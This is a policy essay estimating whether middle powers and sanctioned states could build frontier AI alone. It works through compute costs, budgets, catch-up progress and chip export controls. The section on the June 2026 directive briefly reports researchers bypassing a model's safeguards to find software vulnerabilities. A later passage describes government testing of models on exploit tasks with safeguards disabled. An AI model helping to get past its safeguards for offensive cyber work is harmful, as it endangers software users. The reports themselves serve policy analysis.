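# Whether mid-sized and sanctioned states could build frontier AI without partners

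## What it means to build frontier AI alone

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all such models, and the rest of the world pays to use them over the internet or downloads the few that developers give away. Some researchers have proposed that states develop frontier AI together, or at least control it together. Such a project would leave out some states, and members might later leave. What either kind of state could build alone would depend on its own money, chips, electricity and people.

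Most of the countries concerned are middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that host no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly defines an AI middle power as one that has no frontier developer to regulate, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Russia, India and the Gulf states fit. North Korea fits only loosely, but it comes up in the same discussion because it has built nuclear weapons under sanctions.

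Mid-sized and sanctioned states start with far less computing power than the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that those two countries account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. According to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, the United States had nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, China had 15 per cent and Europe had 5 per cent.

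### What a frontier program consists of

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and the necessary chips can run the model. Running a finished model to get answers or work from it is called inference. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100.

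DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, makes a convenient small example. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates its training at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure that appears in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and in practice a training run gets perhaps a quarter of that out of it. Dividing the FLOP by the practical speed gives about 4.5 million chip-hours. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would need some three months for the job, and at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour the bill would come to $9 million. (The real figure is probably higher, since the trial-and-error stage of training uses chips less efficiently.)

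Woodward and Rogoyski assume that a frontier cluster in 2026 has 100,000 chips, costs three to five billion dollars to build and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The chips exchange results throughout a training run, so they also need very fast links. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training computation in about two days. In three months it could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly fifty times as much. A poorer state cannot close that gap by running a small cluster for years. Epoch AI estimates that the longest run worth doing is about nine months, because a developer planning a longer one would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

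The final training run also accounts for only a minority of spending on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated its share at three companies. It was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, the last two being far smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their total spending. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released. The final run was a minority at all three companies even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others, but the sample is small and the error margins are wide. At those shares, a program whose only model cost $9 million to train would need between $40 million and $94 million of research computing in all.

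A frontier program needs people who can design experiments and who know which ones have failed, and much of that knowledge is never published. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what a sovereign frontier program would take, Leicht (2026) describes hiring from the leading laboratories as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. He expects it to work less well as those laboratories restrict what their teams share with one another. He also counts AI agents as staff. The leading companies already use their own models to write and run code, and a newcomer would have to buy that labour from its rivals until its own model was good enough.

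Building frontier AI also requires data, including text, code, problems with checkable answers and, increasingly, the output of other models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the efficiency gains that people usually credit to better algorithms.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book once and inference to printing a copy for each reader. The comparison fits a public service well enough, and it explains why countries might share the cost of training and then run the model separately. It fits a laboratory less well, because researchers constantly run models to generate training data, give new models practice tasks and operate coding agents. A government that budgets chips only for the final training run will not have enough.

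### Matching, following and arriving late

"Building frontier AI" can mean several things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from running them together.

A state may want to match the frontier, meaning to have a model as good as the best one anywhere on the same date. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of frontier AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a state that matches the frontier one year must spend much more to match it the next.

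A state may instead settle for being a fast follower, a developer that stays a roughly steady number of months behind the leaders. Epoch AI asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could do better than that. They might invent better methods, but testing inventions takes computing power, and richer companies have more of it and pay researchers more. They might also copy the leaders, as a small academic team did when it came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too, and even a company that copied a method instantly would need months for a new training run while the leaders moved on. The most promising option is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI thinks this may cut the computing needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The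 poorer companies will therefore most likely stay behind, at a distance that has been fairly constant so far, though Epoch AI admits that the evidence is patchy and does not rule out a poorer company doing better.

Leicht doubts that a government should pay for a follower. If American models stay on sale, importing them is cheaper. If Washington cuts off access, a follower can no longer distil those models or even observe what they do, and being second is of little value. This argument is persuasive for Canada or Germany, but less so for a state under sanctions, which cannot count on buying the best models in either case. Such a state can still use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and if those are good enough it has little reason to train its own.

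The remaining goal is a fixed level of capability. A state may want a model that can do one particular dangerous thing, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software, regardless of what the leaders can do by then. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why this gets easier. As methods and chips improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it (the paper's "access effect"). The same improvements let every actor get more from its existing budget (the "performance effect"). The biggest spender reaches a capability first and has gone well past it by the time a moderate spender reaches it, so the lead may not shrink at all.

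The computing needed for an existing capability falls each year, which is called catch-up progress, but the rate is very uncertain. The usual estimate, from data up to 2023, is a factor of about three a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a factor of roughly 16 to 60 for the models of 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI estimates several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that the statistics behind such numbers are weak. A capability that needs the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the frontier cluster above would come within reach of a DeepSeek-sized run in about three and a half years at a factor of three, about seventeen months at 16, and less than a year at 60. A treaty that has to keep a capability out of many hands would look very different in these cases.

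### Outsiders and defectors

A state that never joined the joint project has to assemble everything from the beginning. It has to buy chips, find power for them, hire people who have done the work before, and repeat many experiments that others have already run. These preparations are slow, and some are hard to hide.

A defector is a state that joins the project and then leaves or cheats. If the project put data centers on its territory, the defector starts with chips and electricity. Its nationals may have worked on the models and may know which ideas failed, and in the worst case they can copy the weights. The important measure is then the breakout time, which runs from the decision to defect until the state reaches a capability that the project was meant to control.

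The spending figures roughly indicate what the knowledge is worth. If a final run takes a tenth of research computing, a defector who knew exactly what to do could in principle skip the other nine tenths. That is an upper limit, and the record suggests that real imitators save much less. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their computing to final runs, since they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not. However, a defector would have staff who had worked as partners inside a leader's laboratory, and neither company had such staff.

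Leicht imagines a coalition of middle powers and expects the United States to tempt individual members away with data centers and exemptions from export controls. To guard against this, he proposes that members hand over most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the start, in a form they cannot take back. This would limit the assets a departing member could take with it, but would do much less about what its researchers remember.

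### Who would still sell the chips

An outsider's prospects also depend on which superpowers are in the project. If the United States leads it and China stays out, Washington can refuse to sell the outsider chips, and Leicht thinks this would be easy because the supply runs through one American firm. The outsider could still turn to China for chips, rented computing and open-weight models, but China may not have chips to spare and might not keep helping. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing has its own export controls and could hold back its companies' future models.

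*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes proposals for cooperation that includes China, some of which call for a single international project to build artificial superintelligence. If both superpowers took part and enforced the terms, an outsider would lose both as suppliers and have to rely on chips it already owned, could smuggle, or could manufacture. New open-weight models would probably stop appearing too, since Chinese companies now lead in publishing them. Advanced chips also depend on Taiwanese factories and on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. To cut off supply, a project would therefore also need Taiwan and the Netherlands to cooperate. If the members slowed their own training for the sake of safety, an outsider would find it easier to catch up.

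### The directive of June 2026

States have already briefly lost access to American AI, though to models rather than chips. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the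 letter ordering the suspension (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, but the government published no criteria for checking its claim.

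On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it went offline. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future model releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters and quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US lifts* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

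Leicht thinks the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home, used the quickest legal tool, and hardly considered the effect on allies. If he is right, good relations with Washington protect allied governments less than they had assumed. But foreign users kept Anthropic's older models throughout and lost only the newest generation, which is roughly what a fast follower always lacks. The order also worked only because those users were renting inference on someone else's chips. It would not have affected a government running downloaded weights in its own data center.

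### The main answers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* rates middle powers' chances in a race to superintelligence as slim, and Woodward and Rogoyski think only the United States and China have a credible path to independent frontier capability. Leicht thinks a willing coalition might achieve it, and guesses that this would cost $500 billion over four years. Woodward and Rogoyski also hold that "a determined state can always build last year's model". If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes, many states will eventually be able to reach any fixed level of capability.

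These claims are compatible because they concern different goals. The pessimists and Leicht are talking about matching the leaders, while a state that builds last year's model is still behind them. The efficiency argument is about reaching a fixed level of capability, which the leaders will continue to surpass.

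## Cost estimates set against state budgets

A quoted price for frontier AI may refer to the final training run, the cluster that performs it, or the whole program around both. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, cost about $40 million and that buying the hardware for it cost about $800 million.

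### The final run

The $40 million is an amortised cost. Chips keep most of their value after a training run, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assume that newer chips reduce the value of existing ones by 28 per cent a year. Their formula multiplies the hardware's value at the start of the run by the run's length in years and by 0.32, the initial yearly rate of loss. The hardware cost of a run that uses a cluster for three months is therefore about 8 per cent of the cluster's price.

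This accounting makes sense for a company that has other work for its chips the next month, but a state with one project and no customers has to raise the full $800 million before it begins.

The amortised cost of training grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) across 41 models that were each among the ten largest of their time by computing used. Estimates based on cloud rental prices show nearly the same growth but are about twice as high. On the amortised trend, the most expensive run would reach $1 billion around the start of 2027. Poleg charts Epoch AI's database in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the costliest run up to July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, compared with about eighteen times if costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. Growth may have slowed, or companies may now disclose too little for anyone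 to estimate the cost of their largest runs.

The few million dollars often quoted for Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 cover only the final training run. Leicht accepts that the figures may be correct but calls them wildly misleading, because they leave out experiments and the coding agents a laboratory runs for its own use. Training after the initial stage has also become much more expensive since 2025.

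Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in a year, according to Denain and Wu, but the final runs of all the models they released took only about $32 million and $27 million of that. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's training spending went on a single video generator, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, final runs made up about 12 per cent of MiniMax's research computing spending, the same share as Z.ai's. MiniMax's figure is a lower bound, since Denain and Wu could not subtract the research behind Hailuo from the total. This weakens the case that followers save much on experiments, which MiniMax's higher overall share had seemed to support.

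### The cluster and the program

A typical data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This comes to about $8.5 billion a year over the life of the equipment, including the cost of capital. Epoch AI puts the annual cost at $13 billion if the owner replaces the chips after three years and $7 billion if it keeps them for seven. A state that cannot count on buying replacements would keep its chips longer, which would lower its annual cost but leave it with slower machines.

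The model describes a large American company that draws power from the grid, pays average US prices and owes no sales tax on its equipment. Estimates also differ because analysts count gigawatts differently. In another estimate, Epoch AI puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling and other overheads.

The best view of a whole program's costs comes from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic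 spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter.

Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), though Tom's Hardware puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

Staff are the other large expense. For four older models, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run, whereas the company accounts that Denain and Wu examined imply 4 to 10 times. The gap is partly because Cottier and colleagues counted only the computing for one model, not the company's other research, which a government would also have to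 pay for.

### Leicht's $500 billion

Leicht's budget is for a coalition of democracies that wants to match the leading American companies within four years. Its items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 | 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100, with 5–6 gigawatts of power |
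| Political support | 80 | Electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centers, compensation for people who lose out |
| Staff | 65 | About 3,150 people |
| Interim computing | 25 | Rented chips and public supercomputers, until the new clusters are ready |
| Company buyouts | 25 | Roughly half of the coalition's existing AI sector |
| Grid and power plants | 10 | Improvements to offset the project's demand |
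| Electricity | 3 | Power for the data centers |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Access to American coding agents for the first 18 months |

Chips are the largest cost. Leicht assumes that the coalition would need about as much capacity as one major American laboratory has already scheduled, since it would have fewer customers to serve but more research to do. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, the 5–6 gigawatts required would cost $150–180 billion. Leicht's estimate is 1.5 to 2 times that because he expects an inexperienced buyer in a crowded market to pay a premium. Saudi Arabia's plans suggest that his estimate is close. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its state AI company, Humain, has more than $100 billion in planned investment for a target of 2.2 gigawatts, or at least $45 billion per gigawatt.

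Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, made an older projection of similar scale. He extended the growth of training runs to 2030 and estimated a data center of about 5 gigawatts and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Both he and Leicht assume that progress will keep depending on more computing power. If it does not, both estimates are too high.

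Some of the smaller items in Leicht's estimate are doubtful. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but at those salaries they would cost $3–5 billion over four years. He allows another $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, which is more than $3 million per person per year, about ten times the typical pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed for researchers on earlier models. He argues that the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. His $3 billion for electricity looks low. At the American price and rate of use in Epoch AI's model, electricity for 5.5 gigawatts would cost nearly that much in a single year. None of these corrections changes the total by more than a few per cent.

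Leicht warns that he is no expert on chips or data centers and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", though he thinks they have the right order of magnitude. Spending would also continue after the four years. He expects a frontier model to keep its value for about three months, after which the project must train another, and governments to keep subsidising the project until it has customers.

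An authoritarian state could probably omit the $80 billion for political support, and it might have few AI companies worth buying. Without those two items, the total would still be $380–405 billion, and a state under sanctions would pay more for its chips than Leicht's coalition would.

Leicht concludes that private capital markets outside the United States and China are too shallow to fund the project, so the money would have to come from governments, and that no government could supply it alone. Yet he also compares the sum with the special debt packages that Germany has taken on by itself. Germany's 2025 infrastructure fund is €500 billion, but spread over twelve years. For a country of that size, the obstacle seems to be political will and speed more than absolute wealth. Leicht's other reason for a coalition, which has little to do with money, is that a single state could not withstand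 American pressure.

### Who could pay

Leicht's program costs an average of $125 billion a year. The next table compares that cost, and the cost of a version one-tenth the size, with the resources of six states. GDP figures are the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates for that year, except for North Korea, where the Bank of Korea in Seoul makes the usual estimate. Budgets are governments' spending plans for 2025, or for the financial year from April 2025 for India, converted at approximate exchange rates. Fund sizes are the most recent official figures from before the spring of 2026. All figures are rounded but precise enough to compare proportions.

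| State | GDP | Central budget | Sovereign funds | $125 billion as a share of GDP and budget | $12.5 billion as a share of GDP and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $4.1 trillion | $590 billion | None of comparable size | 3%; 21% | 0.3%; 2% |
| Russia | $2.5 trillion | $500 billion | National Wealth Fund, about $170 billion, less than a third of it liquid | 5%; 25% | 0.5%; 2.5% |
| Saudi Arabia | $1.3 trillion | $343 billion | Public Investment Fund, $913 billion | 10%; 36% | 1%; 4% |
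| UAE | $570 billion | $19 billion (federal only; each emirate has its own budget) | Mubadala, about $330 billion; the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, probably larger, publishes no total | 22%; no useful comparison | 2%; no useful comparison |
| Iran | $360 billion | No reliable dollar figure, because Iran has several exchange rates | No reliable figure | 35%; unknown | 3.5%; unknown |
| North Korea | About $30 billion | Amount not public | None known | Four times GDP; unknown | 40%; unknown |

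India has the largest economy of the six, but the full program would cost about as much each year as its central government budgeted for all capital investment in 2025–26, mainly roads, railways and defence equipment. Russia would need to spend a quarter of its federal budget on the program, while defence already takes about a third. The liquid part of Russia's National Wealth Fund would cover the costs for less than five months.

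The two Gulf states could pay out of savings. For Saudi Arabia, four years of the program would use up more than half of the Public Investment Fund, much of which is in domestic companies and building projects that the kingdom could not sell quickly. The UAE has the most savings relative to its size and already invests heavily in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, which is about $60 billion a year, or half the yearly cost of Leicht's program. But these investments include stakes in foreign companies, which can be sold if the plan changes, while a half-finished national laboratory would be worth much less. Leicht's claim that no government could pay alone is still too strong for Abu Dhabi, which could probably pay if it was willing to risk a large part of its national savings on one project.

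Iran and North Korea could not afford to build frontier AI alone. GDP overstates how many chips Russia and Iran could buy, because sellers want dollars or another hard currency, and a state under sanctions earns less hard currency and has trouble moving what it earns.

The first four states could afford the smaller version. At $12.5 billion a year, it would roughly match Anthropic's early-2026 rate of spending on training, research and internal use, and would be about sixty to ninety times the research computing budgets of Z.ai and MiniMax in the periods that Denain and Wu examined. That could pay for a serious laboratory, but it would not keep up with the leaders for long. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year. A state would also start without the trained staff and tested methods that Anthropic already had. Leicht points out that even xAI and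 Meta, which were not short of money, have struggled near the frontier.

### The price of following

A state that will settle for last year's capabilities pays much less. How much less depends on whether the computing needed to match a given capability falls by closer to a factor of three a year or to MIRI's figure of 16 to 60. Woodward and Rogoyski use a rate at the low end, a halving every eight months, and conclude that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026.

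The high estimates are hard to believe over long periods. If the cost of GPT-4's performance had fallen by a factor of 16 every year, a $40 million run would have cost about $10,000 three years later, and at a factor of 60 it would have cost less than $200. Such rates probably apply, if at all, only to the first year or so after a capability appears, when there is most to copy.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 working at a quarter of its top speed would need about 560 million hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $1.1 billion. Denain and Wu's ranges for chip efficiency and rental prices give a range of $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. The table gives the cost of reaching the same capability one year later. The last column uses Woodward and Rogoyski's price of $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000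 chips.

| Fall in computing needed after one year | Final run at rental prices | H100s for a three-month run | Cost of buying the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.1 billion | 256,000 | $8–13 billion |
| Factor of 3 | $370 million | 85,000 | $2.6–4.3 billion |
| Factor of 16 | $70 million | 16,000 | $480–800 million |
| Factor of 60 | $19 million | 4,300 | $130–210 million |

Research computing would cost several times the rental figures for the final run. At the shares that Denain and Wu found for MiniMax and Z.ai, a $370 million final run would imply $1.7–3 billion of research computing, and a $70 million run would imply $310–570 million. Staff would cost extra. Even $3 billion is about 0.1 per cent of Russia's GDP and less than 1 per cent of Iran's, though it is a tenth of North Korea's. The disagreement over catch-up progress therefore matters most for the poorest states, such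 as North Korea, where the higher estimate would be ruinous but a determined government could afford the lower one.

These estimates cover the cost of building frontier AI once. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. A state that wants to stay one year behind the frontier must increase its own computing at the same pace, though from a lower level, so it would need a new cluster long before the first one wore out.

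### Open-weight models as a substitute

Most states can avoid this expense by downloading someone else's model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. The gap averaged eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

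The lag is longer in some fields, such as offensive and defensive computer security, where it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A joint British and American government assessment, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, illustrates what such a gap can mean in practice. Testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws. On a simulated company network, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out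 of them.

A new national laboratory would have less computing power and less experience than Moonshot or Z.ai, so it should expect to lag further behind the leaders than they do. If a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power relied on better methods to make up the difference, it would wait about two years if those methods cut the computing needed by a factor of three a year, and nearly seven months even at a factor of 60. Developers who are only four months behind must therefore be using more than a tenth of the leaders' computing power, learning a great deal from the leaders' models, or both.

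Downloading a model is also much cheaper than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system for running open-weight or licensed models, for government and essential services, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would cost single-digit millions. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but a training program costs so much more that precision hardly matters. However, a state that downloads its models gives up control over the next one. If Chinese companies stop publishing their weights, it keeps the last version it downloaded and falls further behind each month.

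### What the estimates leave out

Cottier and colleagues leave out the cost of training data and of most of the data center beyond the cluster itself. A more serious problem for a state acting alone is that all of these estimates use current prices and assume that the buyer can find a seller. That assumption is doubtful even for a rich company with every licence it needs. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's prospectus describes a constant shortage of computing and links the company's recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A government that approved Leicht's budget tomorrow could not spend the first year's share on chips that year, and if it tried, it would raise the price for itself and everyone else.

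For many states, whether the United States will license chip sales matters more than the cost. Leicht thinks paying for the computing is easy compared with buying the chips without American interference. The coalition he describes would answer a ban by withholding what American chip companies need, including the lithography machines that only ASML makes. He calls this a highly risky bet even for a bloc that includes the Netherlands, and Iran and North Korea have nothing comparable to withhold.

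## Records of who makes and owns AI chips

No public register lists the world's AI chips. Analysts use company accounts, customs records and satellite images to estimate how many exist and where they are. Their estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent.

### Counting the chips

Estimates of the number of AI chips usually start from sales. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, converts it to chip counts using estimated prices, and checks the total against Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next. For Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, analysts rely more on industry researchers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Worldwide, chips from Nvidia,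 Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei added up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Epoch AI also uses company filings, capital spending and its own survey of large data centers to work out who owns the chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, and the combined share of five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at more than 70 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An owner's nationality is also a poor guide to where a chip is or who uses it. Oracle, for example, has a data center on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote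 Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

Customs records track goods across borders, but World Trade Atlas notes that their product codes group AI chips with ordinary processors and computers. Many chips also pass through countries that re-export them. Hong Kong, a re-export hub, was the largest importer of processors in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose by 146 per cent in the year to June 2026, led by computer servers, according to S&P Global (2026). Mexico also exports servers, so counting only its imports would overstate its computing power. Some traders also hide the real destination. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, a gap that Epoch AI thinks is consistent with smuggling.

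Epoch AI combines customs records from around the world with figures for domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Russia share the remaining 18 per cent or so with the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia.

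If the split was the same in January 2026, this remainder came to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. That is ten times what a developer would need to repeat Grok 4's training in three months, but many countries and companies hold it, and some of it already serves Chinese customers. Russia's part is especially hard to estimate because Moscow stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in 2022, and chips that reach Russia through intermediaries may be recorded as exports to other countries.

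Another method is to list individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that 75 per cent of the computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as a lower bound because so much of China's computing infrastructure is undisclosed.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented chips to get about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This is compatible with Epoch AI's 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 15 million is 750,000, smuggling may have added another 660,000, and ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of its total to rentals. A companion article from ChinaTalk reached the same 2.8 million by estimating what China's AI services need. The agreement adds limited support, because the article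 calculated a minimum of 558,000 and then assumed that only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. A share of 10 per cent would give 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million.

### Who can stop a sale

Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers use design software from American companies such as Cadence and Synopsys. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it.

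AI chips are made mainly in Taiwan, where TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing processes in nanometers, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. In late 2023 Taiwan had 52 per cent of the world's capacity at 5 nanometers and below, South Korea 18 per cent, the United States 15 per cent and China none, according to the Federal Reserve (2025).

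The finished silicon still needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC's CoWoS packaging process joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI tracks advanced silicon, packaging and memory as the three critical components of AI chips.

| Step | Main firms | Governments that can stop a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
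| Lithography machines for the finest patterns | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

The United States appears in every row because its export rules can also cover foreign products that rely on American technology. The other governments control only one or two steps each. American control works best when only one foreign government has to agree. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told the US Senate that cooperation with the Netherlands since 2019 has helped keep China from making advanced chips at scale. China still buys enormous amounts of other chipmaking equipment from Dutch and Japanese firms, and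 from American firms that export from outside the United States.

US controls on the sale of AI chips first applied to China, Russia, North Korea and countries under arms embargoes. In 2023 the US extended them to other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as the researcher Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The US can attach conditions to the licences it grants, such as the security and reporting requirements it set for two Gulf companies.

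On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences for advanced AI chips. The same rule requires a licence to supply any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk reports that officials will decide case by case, with no published criteria. They can also block a sale without formally refusing a licence. When ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centers in South-East Asia, the department returned the applications without acting on them. The rule is about Chinese customers, but Washington could use the same approach to stop others who cannot buy advanced chips from renting access to them.

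A licence also does not guarantee delivery. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast even American companies can expand. US policy requires exporters selling H200s to China to show that the sales will not reduce manufacturing capacity for American customers. If the US applied that condition to sales to other countries, a middle power would wait behind every large American buyer.

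### Buying from China

A state that cannot buy American chips may turn to Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the end of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei. Feith cites a lower estimate, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, of 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

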